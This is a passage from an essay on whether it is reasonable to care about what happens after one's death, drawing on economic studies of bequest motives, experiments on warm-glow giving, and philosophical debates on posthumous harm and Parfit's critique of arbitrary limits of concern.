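Such a person may still die rich. Suppose George and Helen are retired, and each has £90,000 and a 50 per cent chance of living for a second year. Their savings earn no interest, and if they live to the second year they will spend whatever remains on care. Both have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of an amount adds the same utility. George gives second-year spending the same weight as first-year spending, and gives no weight to money he leaves behind. Helen worries less about care, so she gives second-year spending a weight of 0.6, but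 she gives money left to her nephew a weight of 0.4.

Someone with logarithmic utility multiplies each of these weights by its probability and divides their money in proportion to the results. The first year has a weight of 1 for both George and Helen. The money they set aside has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for George and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 for Helen. Each therefore spends £60,000 and saves £30,000. If both die after a year, they leave identical estates, even though George places no value on leaving one.

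We can't distinguish George from Helen by their savings alone, but we can by their choice of insurance. An annuity pays its holder only while they are alive, so a fair price for £1 of income in the second year is 50p. George would put his whole £30,000 into an annuity, which would give him £60,000 if he lived and leave nothing if he died. Helen would spend only £6,000 on an annuity and keep £24,000 in cash. She would have £36,000 if she lived, and her nephew would get £24,000 if she died. Yaari proved more generally that someone who doesn't want to leave money will put all their savings into fairly priced annuities.

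Few retired people buy annuities, but not necessarily because most are like Helen. Real annuities cost more than the fair price, and someone who may suddenly need a nursing home has a reason to keep cash. Economists therefore need another way to separate the wish to leave money from the fear of running out.

### Estimates of the wish to leave money

Early studies compared people with and without children. Michael Hurd found in 1987 that elderly Americans with children did not run down their wealth more slowly than those without, which suggested that the wish to leave money had little effect on saving. But childless people may also want to leave money, to a nephew or a charity, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect of a wish they share.

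Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton, in *To Leave or Not to Leave* (2007), allowed that people without children might also want to leave money. They modelled one pattern of spending for people who want to leave money and another for people who don't. Using data on elderly single people in the United States, they estimated both patterns together with the chance that a given household followed each. They estimated that about three-quarters of the households wanted to leave money, and that this wish reduced those households' spending by about a quarter. They concluded that the people in their sample would leave about four-fifths of their wealth, and that about half of this was due to the wish to leave it.

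A household that fears large medical bills will spend less, as will one that wants to leave a bequest, so estimates of the bequest motive depend on how a model treats the fear of medical bills. In 2010, Mariacristina De Nardi, Eric French and John Bailey Jones found that medical costs, which rise steeply with age and income, could explain much of the saving of elderly single people. Adding a bequest motive to their model did little to improve its fit.

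In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (2011), John Ameriks and colleagues therefore asked people how they would divide a hypothetical sum of money between a fund that could pay only for their own long-term care and one that could go only to their heirs. George would put everything in the care fund, whereas Helen would divide the money. Ameriks and colleagues combined the answers with a model of saving and found that people had a strong aversion to relying on publicly funded care, and that the wish to leave money to heirs extended well into the middle class. However, people may be more generous to their heirs in a survey than when the money is real.

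Lee Lockwood studied real insurance decisions in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (2018). If Helen saves for nursing care and never needs it, her nephew gets the money, so she loses little by going without insurance. George gets nothing from savings he doesn't live to use, so he should be more willing to insure. Lockwood found that models in which retired people cared only about their own consumption could not match both how much they saved and how little insurance they bought. Their choices fitted well with models in which bequests are a luxury, meaning that richer people devote a larger share of their wealth to them.

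De Nardi, French, Jones and Rory McGee extended this work to couples in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save During Retirement?* (2025). The savings of retired single people tend to fall with age, while those of couples tend to rise. They estimate that medical costs are an important reason for saving among middle-income single people, and that bequest motives matter for couples and high-income single people. They also estimate that these motives lead couples to pass some wealth to heirs other than the surviving partner when the first partner dies. Bequests matter more in these estimates than De Nardi's earlier work suggested, which shows how much the answer depends on which households and choices a model includes.

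### Concern for heirs or pleasure in giving

These studies are good evidence that many people, especially richer ones, give up spending to leave money, but they don't show that Bob is wrong about why. Suppose Helen wants her nephew to be free of debt, while her neighbour wants the pleasure of being a generous aunt. If both would give up the same spending to leave the same estate, the same function v describes them. Economists sometimes call v a "warm-glow" or "joy of giving" term, but the label means only that utility depends on the size of the gift, and nobody has measured the feeling it refers to.

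The formula doesn't fully capture either motive. Since w is the wealth a person holds at death, v(w) would be the same if the estate burned down an hour later, before the nephew got anything. To represent Helen's concern for him, v would have to depend on what happens to him afterwards. Nor does v naturally represent her neighbour's pleasure, because the formula counts it in the year she dies, but she would enjoy it earlier. A literal version of Bob's view would put the pleasure in the first half of the formula, next to the utility of spending, and multiply it by the probability of being alive.

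One way to separate the motives is to see how a gift changes when the recipient's circumstances change. If parents care only about how much each family member has to spend, then a parent who already gives money to a child should give a dollar more if a dollar is taken from the child and given to the parent. Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff estimated in 1997 that American parents would raise their gift by less than 13 cents. That study covered gifts during life, but wills show a similar pattern, since most American parents divide their estates equally even when one child earns much more than another.

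Equal division of estates counts against a simple theory of concern for heirs, but it doesn't show that parents leave bequests for a feeling they get while alive. They may divide an estate equally because they think it fair, or because they don't want their children to quarrel after the funeral. The second reason is itself a preference about what happens after death.

The economist James Andreoni introduced the term "warm glow" for the satisfaction people get from giving, as distinct from their concern for what the gift achieves. Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman tested for it in 2008 by giving each participant $10 and inviting them to donate to a charity of their choice. The charity received exactly $10 however much the participant gave, because the experimenters made up the difference. More than half of the participants still donated, and on average participants gave away about a fifth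 of their money.

Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie concluded instead, in *Why Do People Give?* (2017), that warm glow was weak in their experiment and that concern for the recipients explained most of the giving. They varied how much a children's charity would receive from another source and measured how much participants reduced their own gifts. The reduction would equal the extra help if participants cared only about the children, and would be zero if they cared only about giving. Participants cut their gifts by nearly the full amount of the extra help, though by a smaller share when the other source gave more.

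In a 2007 study, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart scanned women's brains while money moved from the women's accounts to a food bank. Some transfers were voluntary and others were compulsory, like a tax. Brain areas associated with reward became more active even during the compulsory transfers, and more active still when the women chose to give. If this activity reflects pleasure, part of the pleasure came from the food bank getting the money rather than from the act of giving. Butler would add that people are unlikely to be pleased that a food bank has money unless they already want it to have money.

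These experiments show that warm glow exists and that it varies with the setting. They don't show how much of a bequest it explains, because they involved small sums and living donors. For someone who wants the glow, a will might even be better than an ordinary gift, since they can spend years enjoying the feeling of having been generous while keeping the money in case they need it.

### The end of the world, thirty days later

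Scheffler imagines a person who learns that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death, leaving no heirs and no hope of a posthumous reputation. He thinks most people would feel profound dismay at the news, and that this shows they care about more than their own experiences. Bob can reply that dismay is itself an experience people have while they are alive, and that perhaps the dismay is all they mind.

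Scheffler considers this objection and answers it much as Butler would. He argues that if the destruction of the earth didn't matter to people, they would have nothing to be dismayed about. Their distress may matter to them too, but it is distress about the asteroid. This answer fits Scheffler's general account of valuing, on which a person who values something believes that it is valuable, is prone to certain emotions about it, and treats facts about it as reasons for action. On that account, we should expect a feeling wherever someone values something, so finding one doesn't support Bob.

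The answer has the same limits as Butler's. Some distress doesn't reflect what a person cares about, as when someone on a glass floor feels afraid although they know they are safe. Scheffler expects people to think their dismay is justified, whereas the person on the glass floor doesn't think their fear is. But Lucretius would say that the dismayed people are imagining themselves among the ruins, and that their dismay should fade once they stop.

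Bob could also argue that the news would spoil the life people have left, since pursuits such as research would lose their point. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, Scheffler adds that people's own flourishing depends on future generations. Bob can explain this in terms of experience, since a researcher needs to feel confident during her life that humanity will survive. If nobody detected the asteroid, her work would feel just as worthwhile to her.

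A choice would therefore be more informative than a reaction. Suppose you alone can learn about the asteroid, and you can either take a pill that makes you forget it or spend half your savings on deflecting it and then forget both the asteroid and the payment. Someone who cared only about their own dismay and loss of purpose would take the pill, because it would restore their peace of mind for free. If you would pay for the deflection instead, you want the earth to survive, and your utility function has a posthumous term.

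Even that person might be thinking only of their family and friends, who would die in the collision. To rule this out, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. No one dies early, yet he expects people would still despair. But they would have selfish worries too. In the novel, people hoard goods for their old age because there will be no younger generation to look after them. A cleaner case would be an asteroid that arrives two centuries after your death, too late to harm anyone you have met or disrupt your old age.

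Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, argues that dismay at the end of humanity would not show that people value anything other than experiences. They may be dismayed because the last generation would grieve, see its projects fail and lose years that would have been worth living. In that case, they would care about other people's experiences as well as their own. Cholbi concludes that Scheffler's case is evidence against the view that people care only about themselves, but leaves open whether only mental states have value.

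His argument doesn't help Bob, because the last generation's experiences would come after Bob's death, and a utility function that counts them has a posthumous term. It could make a difference to Ana. If she values her orchard only for the pleasure it will give visitors, she should stop caring about it if she learns that nobody will visit again. If she would still want the trees to stand, she values something that neither she nor anyone else will experience.

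Scheffler's predictions are conjectures, and he admits that people's reactions might depend on details of the story, such as whether anyone else knows about the asteroid. Some people might feel no dismay on hearing about it. If they also refused to spend any money on deflecting it, the simplest explanation would be that they have an alive-only function.

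## Can events after death make the dead person's life better or worse?

People who save money for their heirs give something up for an outcome they will never see. This shows that they want the outcome, but not that it is good for them, because people can choose outcomes that do them no good or leave them worse off.

The philosopher Mark Overvold described such a choice in 1980. A father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college, but his only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. All four sons finish their education and lead happy lives. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that if the father had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time, got over it, and had a long and satisfying life. The father knew all this when he made his choice.

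The father chose the life he preferred, with full knowledge of the alternative. If the best life for a person is whichever one they prefer when fully informed, he did what was best for himself and sacrificed nothing, even though it seems obvious that he sacrificed himself. Overvold objected that a theory of this kind makes self-sacrifice logically impossible.

Heathwood replies that a desire theory can value each possible life by adding up the desires that come true in it, giving more weight to stronger ones, and subtracting those that fail, rather than by which life the person prefers. Suppose the father's wish for his sons is worth 30 units if it comes true and -30 if it fails, and the extra decades would bring him 200 units from other desires. Leaving out the years the two lives share, the shorter life is worth 30 and the longer one 170, so the longer life is better for him even though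 he prefers the shorter one.

Heathwood considers a father who gives up his life so that his sons can go to college. The father's preference is about what happens after his death, and Heathwood counts its fulfilment as good for him. Heathwood holds that the father still makes a sacrifice, unless guilt would have made a longer life worse for him than dying.

In another of Heathwood's examples, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two futures. In one, she lives in decadence, enjoys it, and doesn't mind that everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils, hates it, and no longer cares that everyone else is flourishing. She chooses to toil, but she can't be doing so to satisfy her future desires, because she knows that life will frustrate them.

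### Comparing two lives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy measures how good or bad an event is for someone with a comparative account:

V(S, E) = IV(S, world with E) − IV(S, world without E)

Here *S* is a person and *E* is an event. The world with *E* is the actual one, and the world without *E* is the most similar world where *E* does not happen. IV is the intrinsic value of *S*'s life in a world, the sum of everything good in itself for *S* minus everything bad in itself for *S*. If V is negative, *E* is bad for *S* overall.

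Suppose Ana's trustees fell her orchard ten years after her death. Ana trusted them and died believing that the trees would survive. Suppose also that everything settled by the time she died gives her life a value of 100. These units measure how well her life goes, not what she prefers. What the felling does to the total depends on the theory of welfare:

| Theory of welfare | Her life if the trustees fell the trees | Her life if the trees stand | Value of the felling for Ana |
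|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hedonism | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Unrestricted desire theory | 80 | 120 | −40 |
| Desire theory with the concurrence requirement | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Objective list that includes true belief | 95 | 105 | −10 |

Under hedonism, only pleasure and pain count, and the trees are felled too late to change Ana's. An unrestricted desire theory counts all of her desires, including her wish for the trees, which here adds 20 units if it comes true and subtracts 20 if it fails. The concurrence requirement excludes that wish because Ana no longer has it when the trees fall.

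According to objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, points out that if the goods include knowledge, the bads may include false belief. If so, the felling would be bad for Ana because it would make her last belief about the trees false, even if she had never cared about being right.

Heathwood also mentions Fred Feldman's modified hedonism, in which only pleasures are good for people but a pleasure's value depends partly on whether its object is real. Ana's pleasure in the thought of the trees surviving could lose some of its value if the trustees felled them after her death. Posthumous harm is therefore possible even under this form of hedonism.

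Heathwood doubts that we can first find the correct theory of welfare and then use it to answer the question about the dead, because some philosophers choose their theory partly for what it implies about the dead. Ben Bramble defends hedonism on the ground that it rules out posthumous harm. Overvold restricted his desire theory to events that can happen at a time only if the person exists at that time, which also rules out posthumous harm.

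### Harm that nobody feels

The main argument for posthumous harm begins with living people who never find out what has happened to them. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. Many people think this is a misfortune for him even if he never suffers as a result. If so, an event can be bad for someone without affecting their experience, so Ana's inability to experience the felling does not show that it is harmless.

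Other examples of unfelt harm are weaker. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* suggests that a fatal disease harms a person even if a bus kills them before symptoms appear. But on the comparative account, the disease makes no difference to how well the person's life goes unless they wanted to be healthy or health is good in itself. Nagel's case avoids this problem if having loyal friends, or getting one's wish to have them, can be good for someone apart from how they feel.

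Frugé, in *Value After Death* (2022), uses a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan to connect unfelt harm with death. A man is on holiday on a remote island when his life's work collapses on a Friday. A shark kills him on Sunday, a day before the news reaches the island. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the man's misfortune depends on whether the collapse came shortly before or shortly after his death. A hedonist can agree that the timing doesn't matter, because the collapse never affected what the man felt.

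David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019) defends at length the view that people can be harmed after they die, using a principle about desires. As Asker (2024) states it in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, the principle is that an event harms a person if the person wants something to be true and the event makes it false. In Boonin's example, Alice wants her husband Ted to scatter her ashes on her favourite mountain, but after her death he flushes them down the toilet. The principle implies that Ted harms Alice. It doesn't rule out other ways of harming people, so someone who accepts it can also believe that pain is bad whether or not anyone wants to avoid it.

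According to the review *David Boonin, Dead Wrong* (2023), Boonin needs a further premise to show that people can wrong the dead, namely that if posthumous harm is possible, posthumous wrongs are too. Other philosophers argue from posthumous wrongs to posthumous harm. Breaking a promise to someone who has died seems wrong, and harm to that person would explain why. But Heathwood lists other possible explanations, including the broken promise itself and the dead person's rights. Ana's trustees may therefore have a duty to keep their word even if breaking it would not harm her.

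### Which desires count towards a person's good?

Parfit's case of the sick stranger is a problem for any theory on which fulfilling any of your desires makes your life better. You meet a stranger who is ill and want them to recover. They are later cured, but you never meet again or hear about it. Parfit found it implausible that the cure makes your life go better, and recommended counting only desires about your own life.

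Alice's wish about her ashes seems to pass this test, since it concerns what happens to her remains. A wish for posthumous fame is a less clear case, and Ana's wish for her trees may fail, since the trees aren't part of her life once she has died. In 2007, the philosopher Douglas Portmore argued that no one had explained which desires are about one's own life in a way that would include posthumous prestige. The problem is worse for Ana's wish, because an explanation that included it might also include the wish about the stranger.

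Another possibility is to count only people's aims, the things they have tried to bring about. Ana signed a deed to protect her orchard, whereas Parfit did nothing for the stranger. But if he had paid for the medicine, the stranger's recovery would have been one of his aims, and it would have benefited him even if he never heard about it. Some people may accept this, since his effort would at least have succeeded. Those who don't accept it have little reason to think that the trees' survival benefits Ana.

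Heathwood (2011) defends the simplest desire theory, which has no such restriction. He argues that if what you most want tonight is for your team to win, a desire theory should not deny that their victory is good for you. With this theory, he doesn't have to say which desires are about one's own life, but it implies that the stranger's recovery is good for you too.

### When would the harm happen?

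If Ana's wish does count towards her welfare, Epicurus's argument raises a problem about when she is harmed. She no longer exists when the trustees fell the trees, and while she was alive the trees were still standing. A gap in time between cause and harm would not be a problem by itself. A company that dumps toxic waste can harm a child born nearby two years later, but that child exists by the time the waste makes them ill.

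George Pitcher argued in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) that posthumous events harm the living person. Hauskeller (2017) summarises his view by distinguishing the "post-mortem person", who is dead, from the "ante-mortem person", who was once alive and is the victim of the harm. Joel Feinberg took the same view in *Harm to Others* (1984). He had earlier suggested that the harm falls on a person's interests, which can outlast the person, but he came to think that this treated interests as if they were people.

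Critics object that this requires backward causation, because the felling would have to harm Ana years before it happened. In his 2026 chapter, Heathwood answers with the example of Mia, a smoker who lights a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another. This makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last, but it does not cause any change in that cigarette.

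The felling relates to Ana's wish in the same way. While she was alive, she wanted the trees to survive her. By felling them, the trustees make it true that her wish was going to fail. If it is bad for people to have such a wish, her life was going worse in that respect while she had it, even though her brain and mood were exactly as they would have been if the trustees had kept their word. Pitcher and Feinberg can say that the harm was there all along, although nobody could be sure of it until the trees came down.

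James Stacey Taylor, who rejects posthumous harm, accepts that later events can make descriptions of earlier things true. He argues that Pitcher's defenders still have to show that harm works in the same unproblematic way. Heathwood thinks they need only the principle that having a frustrated desire at a time makes a person worse off at that time. The felling makes Ana's desire a frustrated one, so the principle implies that she was worse off when she had it.

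That reply removes the need for backward causation, but it won't persuade Taylor to accept the principle, because he is a hedonist. An Epicurean could also insist that an event can affect people only by causing something in them. As the encyclopedia points out, Pitcher has to reject that premise.

Some philosophers deny that claims about the future are true or false before the time comes. On that view, it wasn't true all along that Ana's wish would fail. Her wish would become frustrated only when the trees fell. That may be puzzling, but it doesn't require the felling to cause anything in the past.

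Dale Dorsey defends a general version of Pitcher's answer to the timing problem, on which a fulfilled desire benefits its holder at the time of the desire, whenever the fulfilment comes. Heathwood compares this view with several others, and each has its own difficulty:

| View | When the felling is bad for Ana | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the desire | While she wants the trees to survive | People don't usually think they have got what they want until it happens |
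| Time of the event | When the trees fall | She no longer exists |
| Both times together | While she has the wish and when the trees fall | She exists for only part of this time |
| The later of the two times | When the trees fall | She no longer exists |
| No particular time | Never, although it is bad for her | Headaches and other ordinary harms happen at particular times |

The time-of-event view also faces a problem when the person is alive. In Heathwood's example, Fabienne has recently become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers and wishes they had won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. On this view, the loss was bad for her in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

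The encyclopedia argues that defenders of posthumous harm don't need to name a time, because the comparative account compares whole lives. An event can make a life worse overall without making the person worse off at any moment. This argument works well for death, which can make a life worse by depriving it of later goods. It helps less with the felling, because the missing 40 units come from a failed wish, and we can still ask when that failure was bad for Ana.

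### Desires that end before their fulfilment

Cases that don't involve death support the concurrence requirement. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller-coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. Brandt thought that someone planning for the boy's lifetime well-being could ignore this wish. If the son no longer wants the ride at fifty, missing it doesn't seem bad for him. The requirement explains why, since he no longer has the desire when the ride would take place.

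Ana's desire has also gone by the time the trees fall, so the requirement implies that the felling does her no harm. She must still have the desire when the desired event should happen, even if it was already true during her life that the trees would later fall.

One reply relies on Bricker's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and those that are not. The boy may have wanted the ride only if he still wanted it at fifty, whereas Ana wanted the trees to survive even if she was no longer there to want it. But Heathwood imagines that the boy, if asked, would have said he wanted the ride even if he no longer wanted it at fifty. It still seems implausible that missing the ride is bad for him.

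Boonin accepts that events after death can make the dead person's life better or worse, and tries to make this seem less strange. In his example, Chris has wanted for years to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday, but his tastes start to change a week before, and on the day he wants easy listening. If his friends play easy listening, they make the rest of his life go better. But if his earlier desire didn't depend on his still wanting rock on the day, they also frustrate that desire, which Boonin counts as a harm to his life as a whole.

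Asker thinks this reply will satisfy only people who were worried about the rest of Chris's life. Others believe that his old desire stopped mattering altogether when he changed his mind. She therefore proposes modifying Boonin's principle to exclude desires that people abandon or replace, but still count those they keep until they lose them involuntarily. Ana never changed her mind about the trees, so felling them could still harm her.

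In his 2026 chapter, Heathwood finds this sort of answer inadequate. If Brandt's son lost his desire for the ride because he hit his head, he wouldn't have changed his mind, yet we would still seem free to ignore the desire on his fiftieth birthday. Asker counts sudden cognitive impairment, like death, as an involuntary loss, so on her view missing the ride could still be bad for him. A defender's reply that the son's present wishes outweigh his lost one would explain why we shouldn't put him on the roller-coaster, but not why leaving him off seems completely harmless.

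Perhaps frustrating an old desire harms people in a way we can ignore, because the harm is in the past. Parfit imagined a patient who either had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow, and who won't remember it either way. Most of us would hope to have had the longer one, since it would be over.

This reply might explain why Brandt could ignore his son's old wish, but it would weaken the case for respecting Ana's. If the felling harms her only during her lifetime, that harm too is in the past when the trustees start cutting. Heathwood notes that past harms may still matter somewhat. It is also unclear whether other people should share a patient's preference that pain be in the past rather than the future, and whether the same preference is reasonable for frustrated desires.

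Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Some readers thought this committed him to the view that it doesn't matter how events after our death affect our desires. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead* (2005), argues that this inference rests on an equivocation, and also doubts Parfit's case for disregarding desires we no longer care about.

### Frugé on well-being after death

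Frugé defends the bolder view that the dead can have well-being while they are dead. He thinks a person can have well-being at a time as long as they were alive at some earlier time.

One of Frugé's arguments extends McMahan's island case. Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur, is on holiday when their life's work starts to collapse. They lose funding on Friday and contracts over the weekend. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie before any of the news arrives, and on Monday regulators ban their products. Frugé thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the losses harm Aggie until Sunday and then stop, and wrong to say that Monday's ban harmed Aggie on the days before it. In his view, the simplest answer is that the harm continues through Monday.

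However, Pitcher's view treats Aggie's losses alike if it dates them all to the time when Aggie wanted the business to succeed. Frugé's answer better matches when the events happened but leaves no one to suffer Monday's harm. The encyclopedia raises the related worry that the dead can't be harmed. A shoe can lack good things without being harmed because it isn't capable of having good or bad things happen to it, and a dead person seems to have lost that capacity.

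Frugé also argues that people keep the value of their lives after they die. He compares well-being to money in a bank account, which remains after the machine has taken the deposited notes. Suppose Dethora dies of cancer at eighty, with a lifetime well-being of 90. A cure would have given them twenty more years and a total of 130, so the death deprived them of 40. If people lost all their well-being when they died, both totals would be zero once those twenty years had passed, and the death would no longer be bad for Dethora. Frugé thinks it would still be bad, so he concludes that people keep their well-being after death.

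The conclusion seems stronger than the example requires. It is still true that one runner was faster than another in 1950, although neither has any speed now. Likewise, we can say that Dethora lost 40 units without supposing that the 90 units still exist. Frugé replies that facts about past value aren't enough, since the value must still matter for the person now. Those who think a whole life can be better or worse without being so at any particular time will see no need for this requirement.

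Frugé proposes in *Permanent Value* (2022) that the value belongs to the person, who continues to exist after death as an abstract object. Heathwood doubts that an abstract object could have well-being, partly because it isn't conscious. In a later paper, Frugé prefers the idea that well-being is something people create and leave behind. A composer, for example, might write a rule that turns the temperatures of various cities over five hundred years into notes, and the piece would keep growing after the composer died. But a piece of music isn't good or bad for anyone merely because it continues, and Frugé needs well-being that is still good or bad for the dead person.

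In *Posthumous Repugnancy* (2022), Benjamin Kultgen argues against every view that allows posthumous harm. He objects that small harms could accumulate for so long that someone whose well-being was extremely high while alive turns out to have had a life not worth living. If Ana's life was worth 100 units and each year of neglect in her orchard lowered that value by 0.1, more than a thousand years of neglect would bring the total below zero. A desire theorist could avoid this by counting her wish only once, weighted by how strongly she held it. That reply is harder to give if each new insult or broken promise is a separate harm.

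### Preferring what does you no good

Suppose Ana reads these arguments and becomes a hedonist about welfare. She now believes that nothing her trustees do after her death can benefit or harm her. Leaving the orchard in trust would reduce her comfort by 2 units, so signing the deed would lower her welfare by 2. But she still wants the trees to survive, so her utility function ranks the trust above the sale, by 13 to 10. She signs, knowing that she will be slightly worse off.

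Ana's choice is consistent, because the numbers in her utility function needn't measure her own good. If it is irrational to choose what is worse for oneself, it would also be irrational for Ana to give up 2 units of comfort to help a stranger who is alive today. So this isn't a special objection to preferences about the time after death.

Her beliefs about welfare could still affect her choice if she also cares about how well her own life goes. If someone persuaded her that the felling would be bad for her, she might value the trees' survival at 6 units instead of 5. Only the extra unit would depend on the theory of welfare.

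The opposite inference, that people who can be harmed after death must have preferences about that time, also fails. Aristotle reported the view that a dead man can suffer dishonour, or the misfortunes of his children, without being aware of them. Someone could agree that ridicule after his death would be bad for him but not care about it, in which case he might have an alive-only function.

This can happen even if a person's good depends on desires. A man might want posthumous fame unconditionally at thirty and be indifferent to it at eighty. On Boonin's account, posthumous obscurity would harm his life as a whole, but at eighty he would assign the same utility to fame and obscurity after his death. Calling him imprudent assumes that people should care about everything good or bad for them, and the existence of posthumous harm doesn't establish that.

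## Is it unreasonable to care only about one's own lifetime?

Someone with an alive-only function, such as a man who no longer minds whether people will remember him, hasn't contradicted himself. Such a function satisfies the four axioms, and Ana could have used one in deciding to sell her orchard without reasoning badly. But consistency is a low standard, since someone who consistently preferred agony to comfort would also meet it. Whether an alive-only function can be criticized further depends on whether reason can assess what people want for its own sake.

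### Hume's view and Parfit's reply

On David Hume's view, caring only about one's own lifetime is unreasonable only when it involves a mistaken belief. He took reasoning to be about truth and falsity, and a desire can't be true or false. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, quotes his remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on one's finger. If Bob ignores the next century because he thinks the world will end when he dies, a follower of Hume can correct him. If Bob knows that the world will carry on and doesn't care, the follower can't call his preferences unreasonable, or Ana's wish for her trees.

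Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that people have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. In his view, a desire is irrational if nothing about its object is worth wanting. By "irrational" he meant open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He was lenient about odd tastes, and approved of Thomas Nagel's example of a whim that there should be parsley on the moon. But he thought some patterns of concern were indefensible.

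Parfit's best-known example is a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference, who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will be his and how bad it will be, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit calls his preference irrational because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

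Parfit adds two cases that are closer to ordinary attitudes. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would accept three weeks of pain thirteen months from now to avoid two weeks eleven months from now, because the three weeks count as only one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home but won't help those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit says that in each case the concern drops because of a purely positional property that draws an arbitrary line.

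A Humean can accept part of this. Chappell points out that a demand to treat like cases alike applies to combinations of desires. It rules out caring about Wednesday's agony while ignoring Tuesday's, without implying that any single desire is irrational.

### Is death an arbitrary line?

An alive-only function seems to follow the same pattern as these examples, with full concern up to a certain moment and none afterwards. Whether that cutoff is arbitrary depends on what the person cares about before it.

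Suppose Bob cares only about his own experiences. He judges every year by the same standard, and the year 2100 has no value to him because he will have no experiences then. Ignoring that year is no more arbitrary than a skier's lack of interest in August, when the snow has melted.

Victor also has an alive-only function, but he cares about his daughter. On Wednesday he has to choose the date of an operation she needs. His doctors will sedate him that night, and he will die on Friday without waking. His daughter will be in pain for a day if surgeons operate on Thursday, and for a month if they operate on Saturday. Victor chooses Saturday, because his function gives weight only to pain she has while he is alive. The only justification he can give is that he will be dead by then, which doesn't affect how much the operation will hurt her.

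Parfit's objection applies to Victor much as it does to the man who helps only people within a mile of him, but it doesn't apply to Bob. Parfit allows that having no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational.

Victor could also remove the inconsistency by no longer caring about his daughter's pain on Thursday. Chappell similarly argues that the man with Future-Tuesday Indifference would become more consistent, but even less reasonable, if he stopped caring about agony on the other days too. To show that Victor should extend his concern rather than cut it back, a critic must also argue that his daughter's pain matters whatever he wants. Parfit came to hold a similar view about a person's own pain, arguing in 2011 that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony.

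If other people's suffering also gives everyone reasons, then Bob is open to criticism too, but for ignoring other people rather than for caring only about his own lifetime. The same criticism would apply equally to his indifference towards strangers who are alive today.

A Humean can also distinguish indifference to what happens after one's death from indifference to future Tuesdays in another way. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, by the philosopher Sharon Street, describes a version of Parfit's example in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having booked the operation. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) puts it, the man's earlier and later stages are then at war with each other. Victor can't face this conflict, because he won't exist on Saturday to regret his choice.

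The philosopher David Sobel has suggested the principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about. The man with Future-Tuesday Indifference will have a reason on Tuesday to escape his agony, so by this principle he already has a reason on Monday to prevent it. Victor will have no reasons on Saturday, so the principle gives him no reason on Wednesday to care about what happens then. A Humean who accepts it can therefore criticise indifference to Tuesdays without criticising an alive-only function. But Chappell questions whether the principle fits the spirit of Hume's view, since it gives authority to something beyond what the person wants now.

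Victor might also defend the limit by saying that his death, unlike a distance of one mile, will end all his projects. But if a stroke leaves him in a permanent coma on Friday and he dies ten years later, his projects end on Friday, while his alive-only function keeps counting his daughter's pain until he dies. If the end of his projects were the reason for the limit, the function would stop counting her pain on Friday.

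The reply does explain some preferences. A man who wants to coach his daughter's football team to a title can't do so once he is dead, and he may not care whether another coach wins it. But his wish for her to be free of pain is about her rather than his own success, so what happens to her doesn't matter less because he is dead and can't help her.

Ordinary impatience doesn't justify Victor's choice either. Parfit thinks it is perhaps defensible to care less about a pain the further away it is. But someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year gives Saturday's pain almost exactly the same weight as Thursday's.

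### Why stop at the end of a life?

In the LessWrong thread, Bob said that he didn't want children, and also that people who do want them are wrong. One theory that might support the second claim is rational egoism, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever makes their own life go best. If it is correct, anyone who gives something up to benefit the world after their death, without getting enough in return, acts irrationally.

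Parfit's main argument against egoism is the one he used to defend the present-aim theory. He developed it from a question raised by the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Egoists hold that people may favour themselves over others but may not favour the present over the future. Parfit calls this view "incompletely relative" and thinks egoists must give up one of these two claims. Either reasons depend on both who is choosing and when, so that people may act on whatever they care about now, or they depend on neither, and everyone's good counts at all times.

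An egoist can answer that a pain next year will feel just as bad as a pain today. That is a good reason not to ignore one's own future, but it is also a reason to care about other people, whose pain feels just as bad. Both alternatives to egoism permit concern about what happens after one's death, and full neutrality requires it.

Parfit also gives a counterexample in which he chooses a painful death to save several other people, knowing that his remaining years would otherwise have been good and free of remorse. The choice is worse for him, but it seems perfectly rational. Much of what he achieves is the years that the others will live after he has died.

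These arguments count against Bob's criticism of other people but are much weaker against his own preferences, because if people may act on whatever they care about now, Bob may do the same.

### Absence from a place and absence from a time

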